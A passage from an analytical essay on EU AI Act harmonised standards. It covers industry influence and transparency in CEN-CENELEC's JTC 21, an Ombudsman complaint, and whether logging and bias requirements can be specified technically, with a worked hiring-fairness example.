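By contrast, the European Commission cites a survey, launched by JTC 21's inclusiveness task group in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Yet about two months before the survey began, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The membership may have changed, or the categories may differ, since an independent expert in one count could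 be a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot check because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

National delegations hold the votes, so even an accurate headcount would be a poor guide to who decides. Corporate Europe Observatory had better data on the national bodies, some of which publish their membership. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society accounted for 4 per cent of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. At least three national delegations regularly had a Microsoft employee as their head, although the rules bind heads of delegation to the position agreed in their own country.

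The Commission replies that the work needs people with technical and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It adds that civil society is better represented in this work than in standardisation for other safety laws. But the need for companies' knowledge does not determine how much weight they should have when a committee decides, for example, how much bias in a recruitment system is acceptable, a decision in which job applicants have as much at stake as the provider.

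Money also affects who can take part. According to the European Commission, EU grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, and these have to cover standardisation in every field. An evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 that the Commission published in June 2025 found that EU funding offsets most of the Annex III organisations' costs, but that long procedures, the governance of standards bodies and a lack of skills still make participation difficult.

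### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. Kamara raised the resulting case, 1974/2025/MIK, in her Luxembourg lecture that November, while the inquiry was still open.

In May 2025 the group had asked the Commission for documents showing the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. In its complaint, the group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court had held in *James Elliott*, so their drafting must be as open as lawmaking is expected to be. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, including public minutes and a requirement that consultants name their clients.

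The European Commission answered in February 2026. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the drafting in detail and checking the final texts, and said seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. But it rejected the group's main demands, for three reasons:

- Drafts and minutes have no legal effects, so the public interest in disclosure that the Court recognised in the toy standards case does not extend to them.
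- Releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.
- The conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise.

The third reason counts against only one of the group's proposals, because a consultant could disclose a client without having to leave the committee. The Commission said it did not hold the documents, but it admitted that several officials can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its files. Being able to read a document, however, does not necessarily amount to holding it in law. The platform shows which national bodies appointed the experts, but not who employs them.

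In a reply annexed to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC say that their rules keep working documents within the organisations involved. They point out that they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI, through a website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and the public enquiries. These help people follow the work and comment on finished drafts, but they do not show who argued for which wording.

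The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied with the reply. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said it had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and what it does to make the process inclusive. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency. She also noted that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest could justify releasing minutes and lists of participants, a question the Commission had treated as settled.

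The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, she announced that she had asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, though she cannot force it to do so. The outcome gives Kamara's concern about transparency some official support, but it does not show that the Commission broke its duties under the present system. If Kamara is right that the Ombudsman's questions also matter for standardisation requests under other digital laws, the remedy probably has to be general.

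### Should the Commission take charge of contested standards?

In 2025, Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who heads the consultancy Beyond Reach, proposed splitting control of the process between the standards bodies and the Commission. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises this "twin track" proposal. The standards bodies would keep the work where the main aim is to make products compatible or to provide minimum levels of health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over the drafting and issue the result as common specifications where the interests of the people affected conflict with the provider's, or where the need to protect them is politically contested.

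Most of the AI standards would probably fall on the Commission's side of that line. The proposal would improve transparency, because the Commission would hold the documents and people could request them under EU access rules. Yeung and Shaw saw the missed August 2025 deadline as an opportunity for the Commission to step in. However, the Act allows common specifications only as a fallback, so using them routinely for contested subjects would require new legislation. Yeung and Shaw also don't set out the criteria and procedures for choosing a track, which they leave to further analysis.

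The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime.

The Commission already has considerable influence over European standardisation. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge used policy documents, observation and ten interviews to study how the EU steers CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and the international bodies. They found that its methods range from binding legal conditions to funding and informal persuasion. In JTC 21, Commission officials were exceptionally involved in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation, a risk that Kanevskaia also raised in her reply to Kamara. Yeung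 and Shaw's proposal would at least make the Commission's influence visible, since the Commission would have to answer openly for the text.

The proposed replacement for Regulation 1025/2012, which is still before Parliament and the member states, gives legislators a chance to set general rules on membership, minutes and voting. But if it speeds up standard-making as planned, organisations with few experts might find it harder to take part unless the new rules also give them more support.

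## Whether broad legal requirements can become technical specifications

Even a more open committee would need legal requirements that it can turn into specifications a provider can follow and an assessor can check. This is easier for some of the AI Act's requirements than for others. Kamara's work on data protection helps explain why, because the GDPR also sets broad duties and leaves the technical means open.

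### Three functions of standards

In her Luxembourg slides, Kamara uses a classification from her 2025 book, in which standards can clarify legal concepts, support uniform compliance, and translate legal requirements into technical ones that an auditor can check. Her earlier work gives a data protection example of each function, along with its limits.

In 2015 the Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for standards that would clarify the principle of privacy by design by turning it into concrete steps for makers of security products. Kamara argued in 2017 that the request was premature because privacy by design had not yet "crystallised" or found a widely accepted implementation. The request also blurred the law's terms by referring to "privacy by design" where the GDPR requires "data protection by design", although privacy and data protection are separate rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental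 Rights.

Kamara uses certification under the GDPR as an example of uniform compliance. Seals and marks should show people how an organisation handles their data, but they fail at this if people cannot easily recognise them. Common standards can get certification bodies and national authorities to apply the same requirements, but they cannot guarantee that a certified organisation complies with the whole law, because each standard has a narrow scope. Kamara warned in 2017 that organisations cannot rely on standards alone, which "cannot replace the law".

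Legal duties translate best into technical specifications when they have a strong technical component, as with pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers) and encryption. In her thesis, Kamara says standards usually have an "enabling" role for such duties, meaning the law's goal depends on them, whereas for other duties they are useful but not necessary. She also found a mismatch between standards for products and a law about data processing, which limits what the standards can cover. An encryption standard can help an auditor check whether outsiders could read stored data, but not whether the organisation had a lawful reason to collect the data.

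The AI Act avoids one problem that Kamara found in data protection. The GDPR makes the organisation that uses a security product responsible for data protection by design, but the manufacturer makes the design choices, and the GDPR does not cover manufacturers in that role. The AI Act places its design requirements on the provider, so a standard for those requirements addresses the company that can act on them.

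### International standards and EU law

Kamara warns that international standards leave gaps in the coverage of EU law. This applies even when the standards' developers know about a law and mention it in an annex. She made a similar point in 2017 about international privacy and information security standards, which did not claim to comply with EU law.

With AI, the main difference is whose risks a standard addresses. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that existing international standards work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. A company that sells CV-screening software might rate discrimination as a minor risk to itself because few rejected applicants will complain, but this does not reduce the harm to them.

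JTC 21 has tried to correct this in its draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, sent out for public enquiry in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) states that the standard is not for managing risks that organisations face, and it takes many of its definitions almost word for word from the Act. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft standard on logging, defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, citing the risk management draft for that definition. Drafters can therefore close a gap in terminology or scope, though it takes extra work.

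International standards remain useful where their purpose matches the Act's. The draft European standard on logging refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on the same subject. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a division of labour between the two documents, neither of which was final in June.

### Logging converts fairly readily

Article 12 requires logs that make a high-risk system's functioning traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose. The Act does not define traceability, but the draft standard defines it, for Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition is an example of clarification, Kamara's first function, and people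 can test whether a system meets it.

The draft then turns the article into a series of duties:

- The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and by the organisation using the system.
- The provider must choose a level of traceability by examining the hazardous situations it has identified. If one of them could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its source.
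- For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the draft has separate clauses on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review the results.

An assessor can check much of this directly, for instance by running the CV-screening system and looking for the required entries. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), two researchers at Sapienza University of Rome, suggest in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard could go further by specifying synchronised clocks, protection against tampering, and a fixed format that records inputs, outputs, the model version and any actions it triggered.

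JRC accepts that a general standard may not be able to list every event that every system should log, because systems differ in their uses, risks and volumes of data. It proposes a minimum set, such as times, versions and user actions, and criteria for choosing the rest. Logs can also contain personal data, so keeping more of them can improve traceability but reduce privacy. The draft has a clause on protecting logs and privacy, but the provider still has to decide how to balance traceability and privacy for its own system.

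### Bias is harder to specify

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Part of this task is technical, and the draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct the data are, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. But measuring representativeness requires a reference population, so someone must decide whether CV data should resemble past applicants, people with the right qualifications or the working population as a whole.

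The companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers the assessment and treatment of bias in data and in the system itself. The scope published in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) "includes" bias that the provider and deployer do not want, given how they have specified the system. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer. The word "includes" allows for other kinds of bias, and the scope also refers to the AI Act. But what a provider or employer wants is a poor test of what the law prohibits, since either might accept a system that discriminates.

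A numerical example, not taken from Kamara, shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a hiring system that selects 60 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group and no unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 350 |
| Selected applicants | 300 | 210 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 60% | 60% |
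| Share of all applicants selected | 30% | 21% |

The system selects the same share of qualified men and qualified women, but a smaller share of women overall. The provider could raise the overall selection rate for women to 30 per cent by selecting 300 qualified women, but it would then select 86 per cent of qualified women and only 60 per cent of qualified men. If it instead cut the number of men selected to 210, it would select 42 per cent of qualified men and 60 per cent of qualified women. It could equalise both the overall rates and the rates for qualified applicants by adding 90 unqualified women to the original selection, but it would then accept unqualified women while rejecting all unqualified men.

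A standard can require the provider to calculate both measures and specify how. Deciding which of them must be equal, and how nearly, is a legal and political judgement. EU equality law treats a neutral practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A court would therefore ask what "qualified" means and whether that definition fits the job. If the system counts only applicants with unbroken employment as qualified, the difference between 500 and 350 may partly reflect career breaks for childcare, which the equal 60 per cent rates would not show.

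The same judgement affects the examination of training data under Article 10. Data that label fewer women as qualified could accurately record relevant skills or reflect past discrimination, and the data alone are not enough to tell which. Kamara's remark that technical expertise is "far from neutral" applies here, because an expert who recommends one measure as good practice is also choosing which applicants benefit.

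### The case for standards that prescribe a process

The JRC argues that general standards can be useful without setting a threshold for every system. They must contain requirements, because a document that only gives guidance cannot support the presumption of conformity. They should also focus on products and on risks to individuals, and be clear enough for others to verify the results. For accuracy requirements, this means the provider may choose the metric and threshold, but the standard should set criteria for the choice and require evidence that it was appropriate.

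Bisconti and Galisai examine the technical obstacles in more detail. One is that an AI model can produce different outputs from the same input, while standards normally rely on laboratories being able to reproduce each other's test results. They propose requiring stable measurements rather than identical outputs. A tester fixes the software versions and sources of randomness for a baseline, then varies the conditions in ways that resemble real use and reports how much the results change. In the hiring example, a laboratory might not get the same shortlist twice, but it could check whether the gap between men and women stayed close to nine percentage points.

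They propose to solve the problem of thresholds with two layers of standards. General standards would specify processes, types of test and forms of evidence, and separate "profiles" would set thresholds for particular uses. For example, a profile for AI that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first could set a minimum rate of detecting serious cases. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits. This is a good reply to the complaint that general AI standards contain few numbers, because an error rate that is tolerable in one setting can be dangerous in another.

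The solution is less convincing for hiring. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a medical profile could draw on established ways of assessing health technology. Anyone writing a recruitment profile would still have to choose between the two measures in the example, probably with much less agreement to guide them.

The risk management draft is a process standard that requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider must analyse and test for risks, reduce them, and compare the remaining risks with its own criteria. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it contains explanation rather than requirements.

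This leaves the provider, rather than JTC 21, to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. If the standard in its present form gains the presumption of conformity, a hiring company could document why it considers a nine-point gap acceptable and benefit from the presumption as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements. An authority that disagreed would have to show why the company's criteria, or its use of them, breached the Act. The presumption would not cover equality law, so a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim against the employer.

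The text may change before publication. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German public enquiry on the draft ran until 11 November.

### The fundamental rights objection

The strongest argument against relying on the translation of legal requirements into technical specifications comes from Mélanie Gornet, whose thesis Kamara examined, and Gornet's supervisor, Winston Maxwell. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, they argue that compliance with fundamental rights "cannot be certified through use of technical standards", because whether someone has violated a right depends too much on context and is for a court to determine.

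They support this partly by pointing out that measures of fairness can conflict. Critics said that COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, penalised African Americans. The software was unfair by the critics' measure but fair by another. Choosing a fairness formula for a standard would therefore mean choosing an approach to discrimination that could lead to injustice in some cases.

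In facial recognition, a measure based on average error rates can hide very poor performance for one group if the system works well for all the others. Comparing the groups with the highest and lowest error rates would reveal the problem, but small changes in the test can completely alter the result. Gornet and Maxwell also point out that different errors harm people differently. A false match can lead to a wrongful accusation, while a failure to recognise someone can repeatedly exclude them from a service.

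Gornet and Maxwell expect providers to advertise whichever measure makes their systems look fair, and think a standard would give that choice more legitimacy. A threshold could also let a provider declare its system "fair enough" and stop improving it. Consumers might also take the CE mark, which providers put on products to show compliance with EU law, as proof that a system respects their rights.

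Gornet and Maxwell still see a substantial role for standards, which can supply a common vocabulary, explain how to manage risk and define ways to measure fairness. But they want regulators and judges to decide which measure matters and what result is acceptable. This puts them closer to Bisconti and Galisai than the statement about certification suggests. Both pairs want general standards to cover methods and evidence, and they disagree mainly about thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai would put thresholds in profiles, while Gornet and Maxwell would keep them out of standards when fundamental rights are at stake.

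The main difficulty with leaving thresholds to regulators and judges is that their decisions may come too late. A court may rule a gap unlawful only after the system has rejected thousands of applicants, and until then the provider must rely on its own judgement. Most providers of hiring systems will also assess their own compliance. A public body could reduce the uncertainty by setting figures for particular uses in advance, as the Commission might do through common specifications. That would answer the objection that private bodies lack the legitimacy to make such choices, but not the objection that a single figure cannot suit every case.

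Leaving out the hard choices can also make a standard too vague to be useful. Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts for her thesis and concluded that standards bodies avoid these choices by keeping their standards general. She warned that the trustworthiness framework could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. Her warning is only partly true of the logging draft, which is now part of that framework. Some of the draft's clauses closely follow Article 12, but its definition of traceability and its rule on irreversible harm add detail.

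Gornet proposes standards for specific uses, where the technology and context are clearer. A standard for recruitment software could specify in much more detail than a general one which data to examine and which groups to compare. But if it also set an acceptable gap between men and women, the objection she and Maxwell made a year earlier would apply.

### Where Kamara stands

Kamara's published views fall between these positions. She is more optimistic about standards and fundamental rights than Gornet and Maxwell are in their main claim, since in her thesis she found that standards can help protect one fundamental right by supplementing the law. Like them, she does not think following a standard proves compliance with the whole law. In 2017 she also called for regulatory oversight, because a market-driven process may favour the groups that take part in it.

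Her criticism of the privacy by design request suggests a useful test for the AI Act, which is whether a concept has a widely accepted implementation before the Commission requests a standard on it. Logging nearly passes this test. Bias passes only in part, because experts can calculate many measures of fairness but disagree about when to use each. Better methods could solve some of the problems that Bisconti and Galisai describe, such as unreliable tests, but would not settle whether a hiring system should equalise groups' selection rates among qualified applicants or among all applicants. Kamara's 2017 objection was about timing and does not address disagreements that may never be resolved.

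Kamara does not appear to have said publicly whether standards can adequately specify Article 10, whether they should set fairness thresholds, or whether process standards leave too much for providers to decide. Her place on Gornet's thesis jury is not evidence that she agrees with the thesis. Her 2026 chapter covers Article 40, so it may discuss what harmonised standards should contain.
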